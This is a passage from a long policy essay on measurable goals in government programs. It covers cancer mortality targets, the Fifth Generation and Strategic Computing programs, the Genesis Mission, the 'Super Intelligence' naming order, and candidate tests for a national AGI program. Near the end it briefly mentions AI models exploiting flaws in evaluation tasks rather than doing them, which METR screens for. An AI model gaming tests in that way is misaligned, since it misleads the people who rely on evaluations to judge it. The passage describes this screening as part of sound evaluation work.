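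Biden promised to halve the cancer death rate from its 2022 level, which excluded three decades of earlier progress. Halving the 1991 rate would have been a much easier goal. NAACCR had calculated a few years earlier that the death rate would reach that level in 2046 if the existing trend continued. The same trend would not be enough to meet Biden's goal.

The goal's future is uncertain. Biden left office in January 2025, and his announcement did not bind his successor. President Trump later proposed the deep cut to the NCI that Congress rejected. The American Cancer Society's 2026 report gives death rates only through 2023, one year after the goal's starting point, so it is too early to tell from results whether the country is on course. If the pace since 2017 continues, the country will miss the goal by a wide margin.

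### Whether a missed target still helps

DeVita's and the society's targets did direct some effort. Planners who had to find 50 percentage points of mortality reduction could see how many deaths smoking caused, and Greenwald thought the exercise had focused the NCI's work on prevention. Cary Gross, a Yale professor of medicine, argued in *It's time to trade the moonshot mentality*, published in The Hill, that the fixation on a cure had drawn money and attention away from prevention and fair access to care. His criticism applies well to the 1971 campaign but less well to a mortality target, because preventing a fatal cancer counts as much toward the target as curing one.

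It is much harder to show that the targets saved lives. Smoking among American men had already fallen from 52% in 1965 to about 35% in 1983, before DeVita's plan could have had any effect. The goal depended on cancer prevention and control, but in 1992 the president's budget proposed taking $15 million from that work. The Cancer Letter reported that an NCI program to reduce smoking would lose a planned 40% increase.

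A target can also distort a program. David Korn, who chaired the National Cancer Advisory Board, warned in 1985 that as 2000 approached, the NCI might spend more and more on large population studies, "chasing elusive goals" that were mostly beyond its control. There is little sign that this happened, perhaps because officials were taking the goal less seriously by 1992.

The more serious problem is that the officials who set these deadlines usually left office before the deadlines arrived. DeVita left the NCI in 1988, twelve years before his deadline, and Biden left the presidency 22 years before his. An official can get attention for an ambitious promise immediately and leave the failure to someone else. Congress did not penalize the NCI for missing the 2000 goal either, since it was doubling the NIH's budget when the deadline passed.

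Cancer death rates respond slowly even when a policy works, so short deadlines would not solve this. A better answer is to add earlier targets for things that change sooner. In January 1984 the NCI's staff proposed several for 1990, including a smoking rate below 25% among adults and below 6% among teenagers. In 1990 the adult rate was 25.4%, just above the target, and smoking among teenagers had hardly changed. Officials could learn from those results while there was still time to act on them.

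It also helps if someone who worked on a target stays to check it. Byers helped calculate the American Cancer Society's target in 1996, took part in the midpoint assessment, and led the review that reported, twenty years later, that the target had been missed.

Even a halving would not have completed the War on Cancer. Greenwald reminded his advisers in 1984 that after they met the goal there would still be "the other 50 percent."

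## Government programs for machine intelligence in the 1980s

In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project and the United States' Strategic Computing program both promised the public intelligent machines, while many of their engineers worked toward narrower targets, such as the speed of a computer or a vehicle. The same work could therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which goal people had in mind. DeVita and Biden, by contrast, gave cancer researchers and the public the same numerical target.

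### Japan's machines for logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented its plans for a "fifth generation" of computers to foreign researchers in October 1981 and began the project the next year. The name implied a break with the four earlier generations, which had run from vacuum tubes to microchips. The new computers were meant to understand speech and pictures, translate between languages and use large stores of knowledge to solve problems.

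The engineers at the project's new research institute had a narrower goal, which was to build computers for logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the machine derives what follows from them. If Ann is Ben's parent, Ben is Carl's parent, and a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine derives that Ann is Carl's grandparent. Each such step is a logical inference. Workstations of the time performed roughly 100,000 inferences a second, and the engineers aimed to reach between 100 million and 1 billion by running about 1,000 processors in parallel.

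In 1989 the Fifth Generation project showed a machine with 64 processors, which one observer told the Los Angeles Times (1989) was "quite a step down" from 1,000. By 1992, however, the engineers had finished five prototypes. The largest had 512 processors, and the fastest could exceed 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the target. The engineers had also written a programming language and an operating system for these machines. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

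Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist, judged the project by its technical results and was enthusiastic. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) praised it for showing that logic could guide the design of machines and software together, and for the "enormous gains" from running processors in parallel. He also wrote that the project had proved that logic improves software production "by orders of magnitude." He based this claim on general experience with conventional programming, which is much weaker evidence than timing two teams on the same program.

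Most other people asked whether Japan now had intelligent computers, or at least a product that companies wanted, and it had neither. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that specialized logic machines offered buyers little advantage. The engineers' target was also a poor guide to the public goal, because a logic machine, however fast, could draw conclusions only from the facts and rules it had, and nobody knew how to write down enough of them to translate a newspaper reliably. Engineers could largely finish the narrow job without achieving the benefit that had attracted support for it, just as sequencing the human genome did not produce a cure for cancer.

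It was fair to call the project a failure when judging MITI by the promises it had made to promote it, but that judgment was harsh on the engineers, who had done much of what their own plan required.

### How DARPA sold machine intelligence

Japan's announcement worried American officials and helped the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research agency, win money for its own program. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, and the two historians never got full access to the agency's files.

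The program's founders disagreed from the start about what they were promising. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured a pyramid with research equipment and networks at the bottom, then microchips, computer designs and artificial intelligence (AI) software, and machine intelligence at the top. He expected advances to flow upward and didn't want to say exactly where they would lead. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted military products to drive the research. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper also knew that the research was uncertain but saw that DARPA would not get a larger budget without naming specific uses.

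Roland and Shiman compare this choice to Kennedy's preference for the Moon over desalinating seawater. By their account, Cooper's side reasoned that DARPA would surely produce something of value with ten years and a billion dollars, and that nobody would then ask whether it was exactly what the agency had promised. DARPA also varied its pitch by audience. It told computer scientists first about new money for basic technology, then about competition with Japan, and last about useful products for the military. Roland and Shiman conclude that each audience came away with a different idea of the program and later judged its success by that idea.

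DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), gave the overall goal as "a broad base of machine intelligence technology" that would increase national security and economic strength. It had no test for when the base was broad enough, yet it projected that spending would peak around the end of the decade and then decline "as program goals are achieved." It requested $50 million for 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and estimated a total of about $600 million for the first five years.

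### Three military demonstrations

Under this broad goal, DARPA set out three applications, one for each main military service. All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

- **An autonomous land vehicle** for the army would plan its own route, travel up to 50 kilometers cross-country at speeds of up to 60 km/h, identify targets and report back.
- **A pilot's associate** for the air force would monitor the aircraft, advise on tactics and take over routine chores. The pilot would be able to talk to it.
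- **A battle management system** for a navy carrier group would estimate what the enemy intended, suggest responses, simulate their outcomes and write the orders.

DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers could execute 30 million to 40 million. The vehicle's computers also had to fit within 15 cubic feet. The naval system would need some 20,000 rules, about ten times as many as a typical expert system had. To judge the pilot's associate, DARPA proposed to compare pilots' performance with and without it on instrumented combat ranges. That would have been a sensible test, but the plan did not say how much the system had to improve their performance.

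The schedule was less firm than it looked. Roland and Shiman point out that, according to an earlier draft, success would depend on "technological breakthroughs," which cannot be scheduled. DARPA nevertheless started the applications at the same time as the research that was meant to supply their parts, so the engineers who built the vehicle had to begin with whatever they could buy.

The program also received less money than planned, because Congress and a new deficit law cut its budget just as it was getting under way. The budget was $68 million in 1985 and peaked at $132 million in 1988. Some insiders blamed the cuts for the program's disappointing results. That is plausible for the parallel computers, since the cuts delayed their development and left some applications without the machines planned for them. The cuts explain less about the land vehicle, which ran into trouble because computer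 vision was harder than expected.

### The vehicle that passed its tests

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official behind the vehicle, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too cautious and "added twenty percent," then gave up part of the increase when they objected. In August 1984 DARPA gave the main contract, worth $10.6 million, to the aerospace company Martin Marietta. It soon added an extra demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the schedule. Roland and Shiman suspect that the agency wanted something to show at congressional budget hearings. They report these results:

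| Demonstration | Main requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Follow about 1 km of mostly straight paved road, driving blind no more than 25% of the time | 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, 870 of them by sight |
| November 1985 | Reach 10 km/h on a straight road, take a sharp curve at 3 km/h, turn around at a junction and return | Passed |
| November 1987 | Reach 20 km/h, average 10 km/h and avoid obstacles | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h and steered around trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

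The first run was at about 3.5 km/h, a slow walking pace, but DARPA claimed it was 100 times faster than any previous autonomous vehicle.

The vehicle passed partly because its engineers prepared for these particular tests. Its vision system worked differently from one month to the next and had trouble with shadows, dirt on the pavement and low autumn sunlight glinting off pebbles in the road. A program that worked on flat ground failed on hills, and one that could handle hills failed on curves. One company's software for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company could not test it in a parking lot.

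DARPA had also wanted the vehicle to serve as a test bed for university researchers. But in the two months before one demonstration, Martin Marietta's staff made more than 400 test runs, which left them little time for experimental software that might not work. The vision researcher Takeo Kanade visited the site with a panel the day after the successful run of November 1987. He praised the engineers but called the program "too much demo-driven," because the engineers spent much of their time looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next test.

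DARPA then dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed, at $3 million to $4 million a year. Few researchers used it, and DARPA canceled the program in April 1988. The army, which had no plans for robotic combat vehicles, did not object. One officer had complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target.

DARPA therefore abandoned a project that had met its published milestones. The milestones were a proxy for the more useful goal of a machine that could find its way over unfamiliar ground, and the engineers had good reason to work on the milestones first. The project was also still far from the original specification of 60 km/h across open country. But in the summer of 1987, using software from the company Hughes, the vehicle drove cross-country along a route it had chosen itself, which Roland and Shiman describe as a first.

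Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University took a slower approach. Their converted van, Navlab, ran at only ten centimeters per second in early tests, but it let them try risky ideas without an audience. A successor reached 62 miles per hour on the highway in the 1990s. This shows that researchers could make progress without public milestones, but it does not prove that those milestones held Martin Marietta back, because Carnegie Mellon had more time and newer computers.

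### The navy's test room

The most successful of the original applications was a version of battle management that barely featured in the 1983 plan. It was for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor rather than a carrier, and it had more modest tasks, such as tracking which ships were ready and helping to assign them. The navy, not DARPA, specified the requirements. The developers set up a test version near the operational headquarters and fed it the same data the staff received. Experienced officers tried it and told the developers what to fix. The fleet soon used the test version much as it would have used a finished system.

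The air force was similarly involved in the pilot's associate, although one of its scientists recalled the contract's statement of work as "an almost philosophical document" with no detailed specifications. Both projects kept strong support from the service that would use them. The land vehicle had the clearest milestones of the three but lost its funding first, so a committed user seems to have mattered more than an exact target. Navy officers could tell whether their system helped them plan without having to define intelligence.

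### From thinking machines to fast ones

Strategic Computing changed direction gradually. Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, took over DARPA's computing office in 1985 and had to defend the program at a review late that year, where he was told to "clarify the goals, approaches, and coherence" of the work. He came to doubt one of the program's main ideas, that researchers could write general-purpose AI software and then adapt it to many jobs.

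The work on parallel computers fared better. Stephen Squires, who ran it, wanted machines many times faster, and he got extra money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. Engineers can time a computer on a standard problem, so Squires could show progress in a way his colleagues in AI could not. By the early 1990s DARPA had dropped the weaker parts of the program and regrouped the stronger ones as "high performance computing." A set of difficult scientific problems called "grand challenges" replaced machine intelligence as the goal.

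DARPA's shift from thinking machines to high-performance computing was partly a convenient way to avoid admitting failure, since the agency never had to announce that it had given up on its original goal. But Congress endorsed the new aim in the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. The NCI's virus program had no such agreement from its funders when its search for an infection turned into a study of genes.

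Roland and Shiman judge the program mainly against what it told its funders. They conclude that it "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised," though it had some remarkable technical successes. They also judge it against a goal they say it set for itself, which was to connect its parts so that new chips ran in new computers, which ran new software for real users. It mostly failed at that too, because very little of the basic research reached the applications. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, is more forgiving and suggests that many of the goals were premature. Most of the program's veterans told the historians that it had made a historic contribution to computing, but that claim is about the lower layers of Kahn's pyramid, not the top.

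### Trained people and shared equipment

Defenders of both programs can argue that their main product was the people they trained and the facilities they built. As in cancer virus research, this could be an after-the-fact excuse, but the original American plan included this aim. DARPA's planners had found a shortage of specialists in AI and chip design, and they wanted more professors and graduate students in those fields. They set aside $79 million of the first three years' $295 million for infrastructure. The money would buy 25 to 40 specialized AI computers a year, link researchers through networks and pay for a service that quickly turned their designs into working chips.

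The planners did not say how many specialists the country needed, so nobody can show that the program trained enough. They also treated the infrastructure as a means of producing intelligent machines, and counting it as the whole return on $1 billion would be generous. But the infrastructure did not depend on any breakthrough in AI, and other researchers could keep using it whether or not the land vehicle worked.

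Jonathan Bowen, a professor of computing, takes a less favorable view of the spending in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, his review of the history for Times Higher Education. He contrasts the huge sums for AI with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support, and wonders what might have happened if DARPA had funded networking instead. The comparison is a little unfair, because the web ran on the internet, which grew out of networks that DARPA had paid for. If anything, that history supports spending on infrastructure, though not on the demonstrations.

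The training argument is harder to make for Japan. Ishikawa counts about 100 young engineers on the project, so if they had been its only product, each would have cost more than $4 million. The project also published research that scientists elsewhere could use. An American computer scientist told the Los Angeles Times that the Japanese were "completely open" with their results, and Bibel thought that many of his colleagues abroad had built on them. That was good for science, but MITI was responsible for Japanese industry, and Japan's computer companies had found little in the project they could sell.

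## The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence order

On November 24, 2025, President Trump started the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up American science with AI. It uses AI mainly as a tool for other research, such as designing nuclear reactors, whereas DARPA had promised machine intelligence itself in the 1980s. A congressional commission proposed a program to build AGI in 2024, but the Genesis Mission is not such a program. Trump's founding order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), never mentions AGI and describes an effort "to accelerate the application of AI for transformative scientific discovery."

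In the same order, Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." Energy Secretary Chris Wright also compared the program to Apollo when he announced it, according to Executive Gov. Like Benno Schmidt's defense of the cancer campaign in 1971, these comparisons concern the effort rather than the goal. The order sets no goal as specific as Serber's "practical military weapon" or a man on the Moon.

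### The platform and its deadlines

The Department of Energy runs the mission, and its main job is to build the American Science and Security Platform. This is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the federal government's scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. A research team could use an agent to propose a new material, test it in a simulation and send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory. The order gave the energy secretary a series of deadlines:

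| Days after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | January 23, 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 90 | February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 | March 24, 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add more data |
| 240 | July 22, 2026 | Review laboratories that could run experiments directed by AI |
| 270 | August 21, 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

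An auditor could check nearly all of this, just as Congress could count the cancer centers that the 1971 Act created. But most of the tasks are lists, plans and reviews. Only the last involves trying the platform on a scientific problem, and since the secretary just had to "seek" a demonstration, a serious attempt that failed would have met the requirement.

### What doubling American science would mean

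The founding order has no numerical target for science. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that during the mission's first year, officials added the aim of doubling the productivity and impact of American research. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) sets the period at a decade, but states the aim in a single sentence, without a measure or a starting year.

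Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, because 2^(1/10) ≈ 1.072. Deciding what should grow is harder. Productivity is output divided by input, so someone has to choose both, and the ratio can rise even when output falls. Suppose that $100 million a year produces 100 useful results. If Congress cuts the money to $50 million and the number of results falls to 75, productivity rises by half, but the country gets a quarter less science. Perhaps officials added "impact" to rule this out, but impact is even harder to measure.

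Published papers are the easiest output to count and probably the worst one to use, especially now that AI makes them much easier to write. It would be better to measure the time or money needed for a particular job, such as designing an enzyme that works in the laboratory. Officials could time that job now and again in 2035. But a faster way to design enzymes can't be added to a cheaper way to find geothermal heat. To get one figure for all of American science, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each field, and that choice could change the answer, as the choice of a standard population did for cancer deaths.

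The mission also needs a baseline. The natural year is 2025, when it began, but someone would have to collect the figures soon, before laboratories change their methods and the old costs become hard to reconstruct. Officials would also have to specify whether "American" research includes the large share that companies fund themselves.

Even a well-measured doubling would not show that the mission had caused it, since scientists would have adopted AI anyway. The department's March 2026 call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions, far more than it could fund, so it could follow the teams that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost and see which group solved its problems sooner. This would show whether the grants helped, though not whether American science had doubled its output.

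### What the energy secretary has to report

Section 6 of the order requires the energy secretary to report to the president within a year, and every year after that, on six subjects:

1. what the platform can do and whether it is working
2. how far the national laboratories and other partners share computers, data and facilities
3. who uses the platform, including students, and what training they get
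4. research results, "including measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies"
5. partnerships with companies, and any products that come out of them
6. any new powers or help from other agencies that the mission needs

The fourth comes closest to the doubling goal, but the secretary could satisfy it with a list of discoveries. Such a list would be of little use for measuring productivity without a comparable one made before the mission began. The order also does not require the secretary to state what the discoveries cost or to publish the report, which goes to the president through the White House science adviser and budget office.

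### The first year

The department published its account on November 24, 2026, the day the first report was due. It lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 national challenges, 20 participating agencies and a new supercomputer called Lux. Apart from the computer, these are mostly counts of what the mission has started, which is reasonable because few projects could have produced much in one year.

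The Department of Energy chose 278 projects, most of the total, on July 22. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to help build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The department said that selecting a project did not commit it to pay, because it still had to negotiate each award.

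*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes 12 larger awards, worth $159 million in total, that the Department of Energy announced in October. Some of the projects have much clearer targets than the mission. A team led by the University of California San Diego is to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Another project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours. Anyone with access to the results could check whether either target had been met. But the larger database is only a means to better crops and microbes, and the simulations will not make electricity cheaper unless grid planners use them. The department could reach every such target and still not know whether it had doubled anything that matters to the public.

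### How much of the money is new

The White House announced in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (Smith, 2026) reports that more than 15 agencies were contributing. The 278 projects came from a $293 million funding call by the Energy Department alone, though some coverage, such as *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), mentioned them together with the $5 billion.

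It is unclear how much of the $5 billion is new money, and there are good reasons to think that much of it is not. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that on the day of the announcement, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, faced questions from lawmakers about cuts to research and said that total federal funding for science would fall in 2027. If the total falls, even money that is new to the Genesis Mission has to come from elsewhere in science.

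Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request to give the Energy Department's AI and quantum computing office $1.2 billion for 2027. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed capping Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The two figures cover different spending, so the difference between them is not the exact size of the cut. Congress has not yet passed a final budget, and the department is still spending at 2026 levels.

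Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. Free computing time is useful to laboratories that would otherwise have to buy it, but they can't use the credits to hire scientists. Companies that give away time on their own machines also probably spend much less than the stated value.

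The mission's director, Darío Gil, who is also the department's under secretary for science, told Wilkinson that the work was going well but was "limited by funding." He called it "a decade-long endeavor" that could not succeed on the scale he wanted unless Congress adopted the mission as its own. As with the NCI's bypass budget, nobody has estimated what reaching the goal would cost, so members of Congress can't tell whether $468 million is far too little or whether $1.2 billion would be enough.

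Some reports have accused Gil's office of diverting money from other research to the mission, which he disputed in an interview with the American Institute of Physics (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. If the department ends a physicist's grant and spends the money on an AI project in another field, it has plainly diverted the money. If it funds the same physicist to do similar work with an AI model, Genesis spending grows even though the research has changed little. The department could answer much of the accusation by publishing what it spent on each field before and after November 2025, counting each Genesis project under its own field.

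### The four questions

The four questions have only partial answers for the Genesis Mission. Its goal is a doubling, but nobody has said what is to double, so there is no agreed observation that would show success. The official judge is the energy secretary, who also runs the program, although Congress can form its own view when it sets the budget. The deadline is roughly the end of 2035, if the decade began with the order. Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost seven years before anyone can hold him to the goal. DeVita and Biden also left office before their cancer deadlines.

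The order has no closing date. It requires the secretary to update the list of challenges every year to reflect progress and new national needs, and in the first year the list grew from 26 to 33. Annual updates are sensible for a research program because they let officials drop solved problems, but they also mean that the mission, like the cancer program, will never run out of work.

### A new name for AI

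Since the autumn, the Energy Department has described the mission as an effort to harness "Super Intelligence," though its projects have not become more ambitious. On September 29, Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants.

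Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence," in one word, for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Trump's order instead defines "Super Intelligence" using the definition of AI already in federal law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives people have set. Programs that forecast tomorrow's electricity demand from last year's meter readings or recommend films fit this definition. Such programs have existed for decades, so a government goal of achieving Super Intelligence in this sense would already have been met.

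The administration argues that the old name undersells the technology. Trump wrote in the order that current systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use, and that they do much more than imitate or automate parts of human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop, and the best current systems would have astonished researchers then. But this is a reason to rename only the most capable systems, while the order also covers the film recommender. Trump has also argued that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He polled his social media followers on two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

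Even before Trump signed the order, critics such as Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, objected that the name was already a term of art. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence." The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), warns that federal language may diverge from state laws and international standards that still refer to AI. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects that organizations will have to manage two vocabularies that don't always refer to the same systems.

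Agencies have had trouble using the new term consistently. Giella found that the State Department called one of its projects a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then wrote "AI" four times later on the same page. This inconsistency is minor, but the term's double meaning could matter a great deal in a law. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Such a ban would apply to systems more capable than any person if the word had its usual meaning, but under the order's definition it would also prohibit the electricity forecast.

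Congress could avoid this with a better definition. The order gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to propose one, along with any changes to the legal definition of AI. It is unclear whether he did. Giella's explanation of the term on December 6 still used the borrowed definition. Congress may not adopt a new one even if it receives a proposal. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said on December 1 that from next year Congress would reserve the term for advanced language models that had reached superintelligence or come close to it. That would restore something like the usual meaning, but members would then need a way to tell when a model had come close.

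## What would count as finishing a national AGI program

In November 2024, a year before the Genesis Mission began, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked for something much closer to the original Manhattan Project. The first of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the project top priority for scarce supplies, but it did not set a budget or date.

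### Two thresholds in one definition

The commission defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are two different thresholds. A system that worked competently as an accountant, a translator, a chemist and in every other mental occupation would meet the first, but it would fail the second if even one chemist designed better experiments.

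The first threshold leaves open which humans the machine should be compared with. A typical adult knows little organic chemistry, so matching one is much easier than matching a chemist. The second makes the comparison group clear, but it is so demanding that a critic could show it hasn't been met by finding one task at which somebody still beats the machine. An official could use the first threshold to claim success or the second to justify another year's money.

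"Acquiring" is also ambiguous. The scientists at Los Alamos had to build a bomb because they couldn't buy one. If a company already sells a system that meets the definition, the government could acquire AGI by buying a subscription. The commission presumably wanted more than that, such as exclusive control or a lead over China, but its definition covers only what the system can do.

Neither the commission nor Congress appears to have pursued the idea very far. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has chapters on China's use of data and its efforts to control AI technology from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia (2026), the report makes 30 recommendations, and its main concerns are AI, chips and data security. In August the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, had called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation,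 according to the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has five groups of recommendations, the first of which is about building an American alternative to China's cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That goal is narrower than AGI, and a survey of which models businesses use could show whether it had been met, although the committee also found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

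### A battery of cognitive tests

If Congress wanted a program to build AGI, it could borrow a test from psychologists. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult." The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities based on a century of test results and underlies most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI score," and the paper adapts psychologists' tasks to measure them.

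| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

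This completion criterion has two advantages over the commission's definition. It specifies the comparison group, and it has a definite end point, 100%. But reaching 100% would settle only the commission's first threshold, because a well-educated adult is not the sharpest mind at anything.

The published scores are old, however. In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, finds that the systems in the 2025 study fail the test because it requires parity across the full range of abilities. That finding does not show whether a current system would pass.

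Hendrycks and his coauthors describe tasks rather than provide a fixed set of questions, so anyone may grade a system. They accept that graders may reach different scores, and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. That is fine for research, but a program worth billions of dollars would need one official grader. Developers could also train a model on questions very similar to the test. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest rephrasing the questions or writing new ones, which works only if the developer cannot see them first.

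*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises a different problem, which is that an ordinary average lets strong abilities hide weak ones. GPT-5's average is 57%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of its ten scores multiplied together, is zero because it scored zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% and still forget everything it learned on the job.

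This dispute matters for tracking progress but not for deciding when the program is over, because a system that gets full marks on every ability scores 100% by either method and with any weights. But officials under pressure might settle for something like 90%, and then the choice of average could decide whether they had succeeded.

### The length of the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that may be easier to explain to Congress. A system's *time horizon* is the length of task it can be expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times paid software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals on a set of tasks and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer,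 and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR has not said that any horizon amounts to AGI, so Congress would have to choose one. If it chose a single working day, the program would already be finished. A working month and a working year both sound like reasonable thresholds, but they would be reached more than a year apart. Getting from 27 hours to a working month, about 160 hours, would take log₂(160/27) ≈ 2.6 doublings, or a little over nine months at the current pace, so the program would finish in August 2027. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take about 22 months,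 until the autumn of 2028.

The time horizon measure is also inexact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a consistent error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the newest figure would move the date for reaching a horizon of one working month by about four months either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

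A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike most work. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, and METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons in METR's style with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI in their own research. For an 80% chance of success, Naam puts the September horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but only an enormous error could explain a gap that large.

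Some of METR's newest tasks require judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, which is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to show. AI systems may therefore handle problems like Apollo more easily than problems like those of poor city neighborhoods, much as Nelson found for people.

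METR is probably the best available judge because it neither builds the models nor runs a program that depends on the result. Before it publishes a horizon, it uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which a model exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. But it depends on what developers will let it see and publish. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If a national program were secret, the public might not see even the conclusions.

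### Profits and contracts

OpenAI and Microsoft had a stronger reason than most to define AGI, because for years their contract provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had achieved it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through its changes:

- **2018:** OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work."
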